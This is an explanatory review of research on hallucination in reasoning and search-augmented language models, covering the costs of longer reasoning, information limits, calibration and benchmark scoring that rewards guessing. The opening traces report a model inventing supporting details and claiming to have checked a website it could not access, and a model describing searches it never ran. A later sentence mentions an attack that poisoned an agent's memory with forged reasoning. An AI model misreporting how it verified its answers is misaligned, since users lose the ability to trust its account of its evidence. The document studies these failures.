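The traces of gpt-oss-20b show how a model's own reasoning can lead it to answer a question it would otherwise decline. The earlier question about a researcher's honour was what year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The right answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 before declining to answer.

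At high effort the model started out just as unsure, trying 2008 and 2004. It also wrote that the AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which is false and rules out the correct year. Then it settled on "maybe in 2005". It recalled reading a sentence that gave 2005, and imagined a matching line on Mylopoulos's CV. It then "cross-checked" the year against a list on the AAAI website, although it had noted earlier that it had no internet access. Several times it returned to the instruction to answer only if sure, and each time it searched its memory again and came up with another detail in favour of 2005. By the end it was "fairly sure", and it answered.

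Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They found something similar when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the bond set for Jeffrey Epstein at a Florida jail in July 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model ran out of tokens before reaching a figure and declined to answer. With 512, the summary of its thoughts describes a search it had no way to run, in which CNN, The New York Times and court documents all give the figure as $2 million instead of the correct $3,000.

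To go beyond single examples, the researchers measured how far into gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The wrong answer also recurred more often in the longer traces.

The model still took more tokens to reach its wrong answer at high effort. Its traces were over eight times as long as at low effort, so 17.2% of a typical high-effort trace is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of a low-effort one. Most of the extra reasoning came after the wrong answer had appeared. That fits with confirmation bias, but it would also fit a model that goes over every answer many times, right or wrong. The measurement covers only wrong answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

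Neither the examples nor the positions prove that the invented details caused the errors. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between traces with and without false facts is stronger evidence, because it held within the same question. But they observed the false facts rather than inserting them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, that some other property of those traces may explain the gap. A better test would be to plant a false statement in a trace and measure how often the model builds on it. The direct evidence that Yu and colleagues cite for models reusing errors comes from a deliberate attack that put forged reasoning into an agent's memory.

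### Why more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the flat accuracy. It starts with an idealised question, similar to asking for a stranger's birthday. The question has a fixed number of equally likely answers, and the answers to other questions give no clue about which one is correct.

Suppose a model's training data contained no pages about the Halvorsen Bridge. Training would then have produced the same model whether the bridge opened in 1934 or 1937. If the model were asked for the year, its probability of writing a given reasoning trace would not depend on the true year, so neither the trace nor an answer drawn from it can favour that year. A longer trace does not help, because the same model writes every added sentence.

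The full theorem also covers models that have learned something about the answer. Call the right answer A, the trained model M, everything the model writes while reasoning T, and its final answer R. The model may reason in any way it likes, for instance by asking itself new questions, sampling many traces or comparing its own probabilities. As long as each step depends only on the question, the text so far, the model and chance, information about A can reach R only along this chain:

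A → M → T → R

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates. Under the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, no step in such a chain can add information about where it started:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

So the final answer cannot carry more information about the truth than training left in the model. Fano's inequality turns this into an error rate. With m equally likely answers and information in bits, it gives:

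probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) ÷ log₂ m

Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers and the model has one bit of information about which is correct. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, so the probability of error is at least 1 − 2 ÷ 10, or 80%. The model will be right at most 20% of the time, however long it reasons.

One bit is an average that can arise in different ways. If training ruled out half the candidates, the model must guess among the remaining 512 and is right about 0.2% of the time. If training had a one in ten chance of storing the answer outright, the model is right about 10% of the time. Both accuracies are well below the 20% limit. The limit is fairly loose, since even with no information it would be 10%, while a blind guess would be right only once in 1,024 attempts.

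The formula counts "I don't know" as an error, so it sets an upper limit on accuracy, but the rate of false answers also depends on how often the model answers. If accuracy cannot exceed 20%, a model that attempts 90% of the questions must answer at least 70% of all questions incorrectly.

The theorem does not imply that longer reasoning will lead a model to attempt more questions. A model that declined every question would satisfy the theorem and give no false answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they base their claim that longer reasoning adds false answers on the experiments.

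### What the limit leaves unexplained

The same limit applies to a model at low effort or with reasoning switched off, so it can explain why accuracy stopped rising only if the models were already close to it at low effort. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much information their models had stored. They suggest that a modest amount of reasoning is enough to retrieve the information a model has stored, which is plausible. But strong models may still be some way below the limit on well-documented facts, since even with reasoning GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall some of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found the models had stored.

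The limit also weakens when some answers are much more likely than others. Zhao and colleagues' version for this case replaces the leading 1 with the uncertainty in the answer divided by log₂ m. Suppose 1,024 answers are possible, but a few are so common that the uncertainty is only 3 bits instead of 10. With one bit of information in the model, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops from 80% to 10%. Many real questions have uneven odds like these. For example, someone who knows when most road bridges were built can guess the decade of the Halvorsen Bridge without having read about it.

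Other questions, like the one about Princess Diana, require a model to combine facts it has learned. Zhao and colleagues say that their theorem does not rule out gains on such questions, but the theorem does not explain the errors on them either. *FRAMES* includes a question about the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years earlier. The right answer is Handsome Jack, from *Borderlands 2*. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, picked a game from 2014 and answered "The Ark". Late in the trace it considered the correct dates, 2022 and 2012, which would have led it to *Borderlands 2*, but it dismissed them.

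*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of hallucination cases in reasoning models are errors about facts the model has learned but gets wrong because of the surrounding reasoning. If that share holds more widely, missing information accounts for a minority of the false statements in reasoning traces, and better reasoning could in principle prevent the rest.

The theorem also assumes that the model has no outside source. A search engine adds one, which can raise the limit. In the same paper, GPT-5 mini benefited from longer reasoning once it could search.

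### Several attempts instead of one long one

A model can also use more computation by answering the same question several times and taking a majority vote. This adds no evidence either, and the theorem applies in the same way. Zhao and colleagues tested majority voting with five models on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, using up to 15 attempts per question.

Accuracy again changed little. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain on SimpleQA, 4 points with 15 times the computation. But the share of wrong answers fell for all five models, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, around 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. GPT-5 mini and o3-mini were among the models that gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer in a single trace.

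Most of the improvement came from models declining to answer. When voting removed an error on SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini declined to answer in 73.9% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 96.7%. Less of Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement came from declining, especially on FACTS Parametric, where two-thirds of the errors it avoided became correct answers.

Voting and longer reasoning probably give different results because separate attempts cannot build on each other. If a model lacks the date Mylopoulos became a fellow, one attempt may answer 2005 and another 2008, while several answer "I don't know", which then wins the vote. In a single long trace, the first guess remains in the context and influences everything after it. The findings against more computation without new evidence therefore apply only to computation used for one long trace.

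### Invented terms, long answers and newer models

gpt-oss-20b had the largest rise in wrong answers on SimpleQA, but more reasoning helped it in another test. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 plausible terms and names from parts of real ones, such as "Octave of Florian", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any answer that treats such a thing as real counts as a hallucination. When the questions asked for the place associated with an invented term, gpt-oss-20b made something up 72.7% of the time at low effort and 43.9% at medium. It improved in all eight combinations of question type and subset.

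Those figures exclude responses in which the model ran out of tokens before answering. This happened especially at medium and high effort, so the medium-effort results may be too favorable, and there are no high-effort results. Invented terms may also be easier to reject than real but obscure facts, because a model can detect that the parts do not belong together. Still, across models and question types, abstention on invented terms correlated fairly strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78). The result is a good reason not to treat the rise on SimpleQA as a fixed property of the model.

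*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found a pattern more like GPT-5's. The paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases with too little information for a diagnosis. The model gave a diagnosis in 24.2% of them without thinking, in 18.9% with a thinking budget of 128 tokens and in 23.2% with 2,048. At the largest budget, it also withheld a diagnosis in 71.4% of the cases that did contain enough information, so it was not generally inclined to diagnose.

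Training can have a larger effect than the length of reasoning. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test that includes many unanswerable questions, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct declined 66% of the questions it should have declined. The distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it was slightly more accurate (81% against 78%) but declined only 46%. OpenAI's o1 declined 66%, the same as the original Llama, and was 80% accurate, so reasoning models are not always worse at abstaining.

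Yu and colleagues looked for stricter evidence of a trade-off: a single controlled change that makes a model better at reasoning and less reliable on facts. None of the 58 sources they checked provided it. They class the experiments of Zhao and colleagues as unresolved on this point because the number of tokens doesn't measure reasoning ability and the results depend on how willing the models are to answer. These objections don't affect the narrower finding that false answers rose with reasoning length in several models. Yu and colleagues also stress that they found a gap in how researchers design and report studies, which doesn't rule out the trade-off.

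Zhao and colleagues used only questions with short answers. In long answers, a model can add false claims by writing more, even if it attempts no more questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did this at high effort on HalluHard's legal questions, but GPT-5.2 did not.

The 14 models also all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the closed-book test, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77% of the questions correctly at high effort, 78% at extra-high and 79% at maximum. Its net scores were 64, 65 and 67, so it was wrong on about 13%, 13% and 12% of all questions. With more effort, it gave slightly more right answers and showed no visible increase in wrong ones, although rounding could hide a change of a point. On the previous version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high. These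 comparisons all start at high effort, whereas the largest increases Zhao and colleagues measured were between low and high effort.

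## The view that searching supplies what reasoning cannot

The information limit that Zhao and colleagues derive no longer holds once a model can search, because the search results may contain the missing fact. On this view, extra computation helps when a model can use it to find and read evidence, and does little otherwise.

### How a search loop finds a missing fact

One question in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of search agents (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), asks for the title of a 1980s animated film. The clues are that a 2023 article analyses the film's allegorical theme, and that someone with the same name as the article's author once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal, an architecture award. A model without search would have to connect the medal, the article and the film from memory.

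With search, a model can look for one link at a time. A query about allegory in animated films would return far too many articles, so the model might start with the medal and find a page that lists recipients but doesn't mention films. The model compares this result with the question, identifies the article as still missing, and searches for each recipient's name together with "animated film" and "allegory". When an article from 2023 turns up, the model reads it to identify the film, checks the film's release date and stops. The later queries required names from the first result, so one round of searching would not have been enough.

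In BrowseComp-Plus, each query returns five documents, and the program adds the first 512 tokens of each to the model's context. No outside signal indicates when the model has read enough, so the model has to decide when to stop.

### Training a model to search

Developers can teach this behavior with reinforcement learning. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, use an open method called Search-R1. The model attempts each practice question several times and can query a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A program rewards an attempt if the final answer matches the known answer and the text follows the required order of reasoning, query and results. The program doesn't grade individual queries, but useful ones become more common because they tend to come before right answers.

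Xuan and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. On Natural Questions, a set of real search engine queries, the model got 15.5% right without search, 34.3% when they only told it how to search, and 43.1% after training. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the figures were 18.7%, 22.4% and 27.4%.

Such training does not necessarily teach a model to keep searching. On BrowseComp-Plus, a Search-R1 model with 32 billion parameters made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than 20. The Search-R1 model answered at most 10.4% of the questions correctly, the same as Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model.

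### GPT-5 mini with and without search

The most direct evidence on this view comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 mini the same 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus with and without a search tool and varied how much computation it used. With search, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without search, its accuracy did not change when it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and its wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

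Abstention does not explain the improvement with search, because the model attempted slightly more questions as computation increased. By subtraction, it declined 42.2% of the questions at the lowest level of computation and 39.0% at the highest. The share of its attempts that were wrong fell from about 29% to 13%. In the closed-book experiments, by contrast, most of the errors that models avoided by reasoning longer became refusals.

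With 200 questions, each figure could be off by several points, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of questions matters more. BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from OpenAI's BrowseComp, whose writers deliberately made the answers hard to find, so a model without search is unlikely to answer them correctly. Chen and colleagues also kept only the 830 questions for which their annotators could confirm the evidence, and put that evidence into a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. On the open web, the evidence may be missing or wrong. Zhao and colleagues used only verified questions, following *FineVerify* (2026), in which some of the same researchers found and corrected errors in the benchmark.

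### More reasoning or more evidence

A model set to reason more also searches more, so the experiment cannot separate the two. Chen and colleagues measured both for gpt-oss-20b on all 830 questions:

| Effort | Searches per question | Relevant documents found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1.9 | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| medium | 13.6 | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| high | 23.9 | 49.3% | 34.6% |

The researchers also changed the search engine while keeping the model and its effort the same. GPT-5 got 55.9% right with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that compares meanings. It made fewer searches with the better engine, 21.7 instead of 23.2, so the improvement came from better results rather than more searches.

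In another test, GPT-4.1, which does not write a reasoning trace, received all the documents that annotators had marked as evidence, so it did not have to search. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to find the documents itself with the better search engine. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 83.3%. This is the best evidence that missing documents, more than a lack of reasoning, cause wrong answers to these questions. But finding the documents also takes reasoning. Qwen3-32B made only about one search per question, so it seldom found the documents it could have understood.

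Systems have improved considerably since then. *R&D Benchmarks 2024-2026*, a web page by the company LightOn, lists a top accuracy of 87.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, for an entry that uses the company's own search model. Other tests are still difficult. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test with Korean browsing questions, at 45.7%.

### Search scores on the FACTS leaderboard

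Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on two sets of short questions, one closed-book and one with a search tool. The figures below are percentages of all questions. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages of right answers and refusals.

| Model | Closed-book, correct | Closed-book, wrong | With search, correct | With search, wrong |
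|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 63.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.9 | 9.6 |

The large differences between models' scores with and without search can't show how much search helped, because the two sets contain different questions. For the closed-book set, the researchers took questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia, then kept only those that five open models all got wrong. Most questions in the search set need several steps, such as finding the earliest film by the creator of *The Sopranos*, and the researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The scores do show that models with similar search results can differ widely in factual knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 and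 GPT-5 were less than 5 points apart with search and 25 points apart without it.

SimpleQA results allow a rough comparison of GPT-5 with and without search. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% with reasoning and web search. Zhao and colleagues measured 41.4% at low effort in a closed-book sample, although their instruction to answer only when sure probably lowered that figure.

### Long answers with web search

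A model can answer a short question once it finds one fact, but every claim in a long answer needs support. Fan and colleagues compared two models with and without web search on HalluHard. The table shows hallucination rates without search, then with it, as a share of the checked claims (or, for programming, of all responses).

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
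| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search helped GPT-5.2 much more than reasoning did. Reasoning lowered its average error rate by 5 points, from 58.8% to 53.8%, and adding search lowered it by almost 16 more. On legal questions, however, reasoning lowered the rate by 13 points and search raised it slightly. Many of these questions resemble bar exam problems, so a missing document may seldom be the cause of an error. But search improved Opus 4.5's results on the same questions, so the type of question can't be the whole explanation.

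The two increases in the table, GPT-5.2's on law and Opus 4.5's on programming, are only 2 and 3 points. With so few conversations, they could easily be due to chance, so they show only that search did not measurably help there, not that it did harm. Fan and colleagues used each company's default search settings, which do not require the model to search, so Opus 4.5 may not have looked up many of the functions it used.

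### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues dispute the common belief that web search solves hallucination. Their main evidence comes from the research questions, where they report reference failures and content failures separately. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall rate gives the rate of claims that fail only because the cited source doesn't support them.

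| Share of checked claims | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fails | 28.1% → 6.4% | 38.6% → 7.0% |
| Content fails | 73.8% → 51.6% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| Content fails, but reference is correct | 47.2% → 46.2% | 45.4% → 22.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures for both models, but less than a third of GPT-5.2's content failures and about two-thirds of Opus 4.5's. The last row shows the difference most clearly. With search, GPT-5.2 gave far fewer faulty references, but the share of its claims citing a real source that did not support them fell only slightly.

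The models' tools are one likely cause. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, and the models could not open these directly from the search results. A results page is enough to get a paper's title, authors and year right, but details of its methods and findings are often only in the full text. A model that has read only the abstract may fill in these details from memory or guess them.

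Claude also cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in content failures. If so, Opus 4.5 did better partly because it relied on pages it could read, and it might not be more accurate about a specialist paper. The medical results fit this explanation. Fan and colleagues based those questions on guidelines published as PDFs, and GPT-5.2's rate with search was again about 20 points above Opus 4.5's.

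Supporters of search can reply that the objection applies to poor reading tools rather than to search itself. Fan and colleagues partly agree. They expect more computation and proper reading of the underlying documents to reduce errors in detailed, cited claims, which they consider easier to fix than errors about obscure facts.

Chen and colleagues tested a tool of this kind by letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens. It opened about two documents per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B opened about one document for every four questions and gained only 1.3 points, so a reading tool helps only if the model uses it. The questions were short and had one right answer, so the result doesn't show how many unsupported citations the tool would prevent. Running HalluHard's research questions again with a PDF reader would test this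 directly.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Searching may also make a model more certain of its mistakes. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Xuan and colleagues note that earlier tests found search agents to be worse calibrated than models working alone, and they investigated whether all tools have this effect. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for its confidence in three conditions: without tools, with instructions for using a tool, and after training with the tool. They then averaged its confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

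| Questions and tool | No tool | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, while a code-running tool lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A program produces a definite result or an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, even if it doesn't answer the question. The code results also make it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone caused the overconfidence. But the model is very small and was already far too confident without any tool.

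Commercial search products have shown the same weakness. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a test of hard Chinese browsing questions, reports calibration errors of 39% to 65% for five of these products. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. DeepSeek's product had the largest error and answered only 7.6% of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 73%.

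Stronger models can be less overconfident than this when they search. On BrowseComp-Plus with the better search engine, the calibration error was 54.7% for GPT-4.1 but only 9.1% for GPT-5. With more reasoning effort, the error fell from 36.3% to 27.8% for gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration without search, so their figures don't show how search affected it.

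Training can also reduce the problem. Search-R1's usual reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on how sure the model says it is. Xuan and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and changed the reward to:

right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Any right answer gets at least 1, and any wrong one gets at most 0. A simpler formula, which subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives 0 to any answer with no confidence, right or wrong, so a model could learn to give wrong answers and report no confidence in them. The new training cut calibration error by up to 68% compared with other methods, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary search training.

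### Searching more than a question needs

Some questions have no answer to find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some assume something false (how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out necessary information (the capital of Georgia, without saying whether the country or the US state). The right response to such questions is to decline, point out the problem or ask for clarification.

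Nine models answered the questions with and without searching Wikipedia. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of proper responses to unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. For most models, the harm was small compared with the gain. More than half of the average drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, although Kimi-K2 improved slightly.

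Xie and colleagues also allowed o4-mini between zero and 19 searches. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the first search, and accuracy levelled off after about seven, but the model kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions as searches increased. With search available, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on answerable questions only from 74.1% to 74.6% and almost tripled the cost per correct response. Further searching adds little on questions that one or two searches can settle, but GPT-5 mini gained almost 12 points from more computation on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers take many steps to find.

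Models may fail to decline unanswerable questions partly because of what the web contains. People write mostly about what they know, and seldom publish pages that explain why a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign of the problem. When all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, the six models in this analysis declined at most 20% of the time. When all of them pointed to a problem, the models declined at least 89% of the time. The questions themselves may explain some of this gap, because an obviously absurd question is easier to decline and may also bring up more pages that point out the absurdity.

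Simple instructions helped more than adding documents. When Xie and colleagues told six models that they could decline, proper responses to unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and examples of good refusals raised them to 63.4%. Both changes lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by less than 2 points. Adding ten artificial documents per question that explained the problem raised proper responses by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked them too low or because ordinary pages outnumbered them.

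## Whether the extra errors come from missing knowledge or readiness to guess

When Xie and colleagues told models that they could decline, the models handled more unanswerable questions properly and lost little accuracy on the others. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the new errors from longer reasoning were on questions the model had earlier declined. Both results suggest that models could have withheld many of their wrong answers. If longer reasoning mainly makes a model readier to answer, developers can correct this through training and scoring. OpenAI takes this view in *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of research discussed below, which says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. But if a model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, developers can only make it decline more often, which will remove right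 answers along with wrong ones.

The answers that a model adds or withdraws help show whether its extra errors come from missing knowledge or readiness to guess. Suppose a model gives 80 answers, half of them right, and then withdraws 20. If it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, about 10 of the withdrawn answers will be right. If only two are right, it can distinguish them to some extent.

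GPT-5's SimpleQA results allow a rough version of this test. At low effort, about 74% of its attempts were right. At high effort, it gave about 9 more wrong answers per 100 questions and only two or three more right ones, so roughly a fifth of the additional answers were right. This means that at low effort the model had mostly been declining questions whose answers it didn't know. The extra errors came from both missing knowledge and a greater readiness to answer without it.

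### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would make some errors even if the documents contained none.

The proof compares writing with sorting. Anyone with a model that assigns high probability to valid statements and low probability to invalid ones can use it to sort one kind from the other. If the sorting goes wrong, the model must also write invalid statements:

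error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid responses ÷ invalid responses) − δ

The term δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. For a stranger's birthday, the middle term is also small because there are 364 wrong dates. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones if it has never seen that person's birthday. For facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many facts the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

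The argument about missing knowledge applies only to a model fresh from pretraining, because developers can later train the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute the confident errors that survive this later training to the way researchers score models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit. With scoring like this, a guess may earn a point and can never lose one. Developers choose data, methods and models by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

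A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs p points and declining earns nothing. A model that has a probability c of being right can expect this score if it answers:

c × 1 − (1 − c) × p = c × (1 + p) − p

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which gives the break-even rule:

c > p ÷ (1 + p)

With no penalty for errors, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%. (The 2025 preprint lists 2 points for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 20% chance of being right about the opening of the Halvorsen Bridge can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering if there is no penalty, and to lose 0.6 if the penalty is 1 point. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove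 the incentive to guess, because scoring without a penalty still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to settle the question.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer under a 3-point penalty and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Scoring can therefore correct a readiness to guess, but it cannot by itself make the model's confidence accurate.

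### Telling models what a wrong answer costs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four models all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA for the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They then tried a simple way to withhold doubtful answers. Each model answered the question twice, independently, and compared its answers. If they agreed, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined.

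The first two columns below show percentages of all questions, without and with this check. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores. The last two columns, also calculated from those scores, compare all the original attempts with the answers that the check removed.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Original attempts that were right | Withdrawn answers that were right |
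|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 72% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 53% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 55% | 23% |

The withdrawn answers were right at most about half as often as the original attempts. If the models could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the last two columns would match. The check used no outside evidence, so the models' own answers contained useful information about which ones to trust. But it also lowered every model's share of right answers, by between 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13 for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds.

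The researchers also tried what they call an open rubric, telling the models how their answers would be scored. With a penalty of 1 point per error, this instruction alone raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 that only correct answers would earn credit, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. It had originally declined about a third of the questions, so at most around a quarter of the answers it had withheld were right, compared with 55% of those it had given. This suggests that it had declined sensibly.

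All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but they did not adjust accurately enough for the larger penalties. Without the consistency check, their average scores were negative at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored better by declining every question. The negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of a model's attempts were right at 3 points and fewer than 90% at 9 points, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above those levels.

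Accuracy scores can mislead, as two older OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rules in the question, GPT-5 mini became the more accurate of the two, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing rather than knowing more.

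These experiments show that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard, but they do not test whether years of such scoring caused the models to guess. Testing that would require training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Accuracy and caution in models from 2026

The closed-book test AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model gains from answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it gave few wrong answers. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next, mainly because they gave many right ones. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 on version 1.1, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

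Some of the changes in between came almost entirely from models declining to answer more often. On the first version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, so it was wrong on about 22%. The newer model gave just over half as many wrong answers and nearly the same number of right ones. Since the two are separate models, the newer one may have declined some questions the older one got right and made up for them with new knowledge. Even so, accuracy and readiness to guess can change independently. GPT-5.5, at its extra-high effort level, was slightly more accurate than either, at 57%, but had a net score of 20, so it was wrong on about 37% of the questions.

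Google's Gemini 4 models are more cautious still. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, 4% of the questions it does not answer correctly. The share of all questions that it gets wrong is:

wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon answers at most 4% of questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% at maximum effort, but it is also considerably more accurate. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy at medium effort is at most about 65%, compared with 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. The 65% limit follows from Gemini 4 Carbon's small share of wrong answers and its net score, which is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 64.

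Whether a cautious model is better than a bolder one depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose the cautious model is right on 50% of questions and wrong on 2%, while the bolder one is right on 79% and wrong on 12%. The bolder model gives 29 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per hundred questions. It is better unless a wrong answer does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

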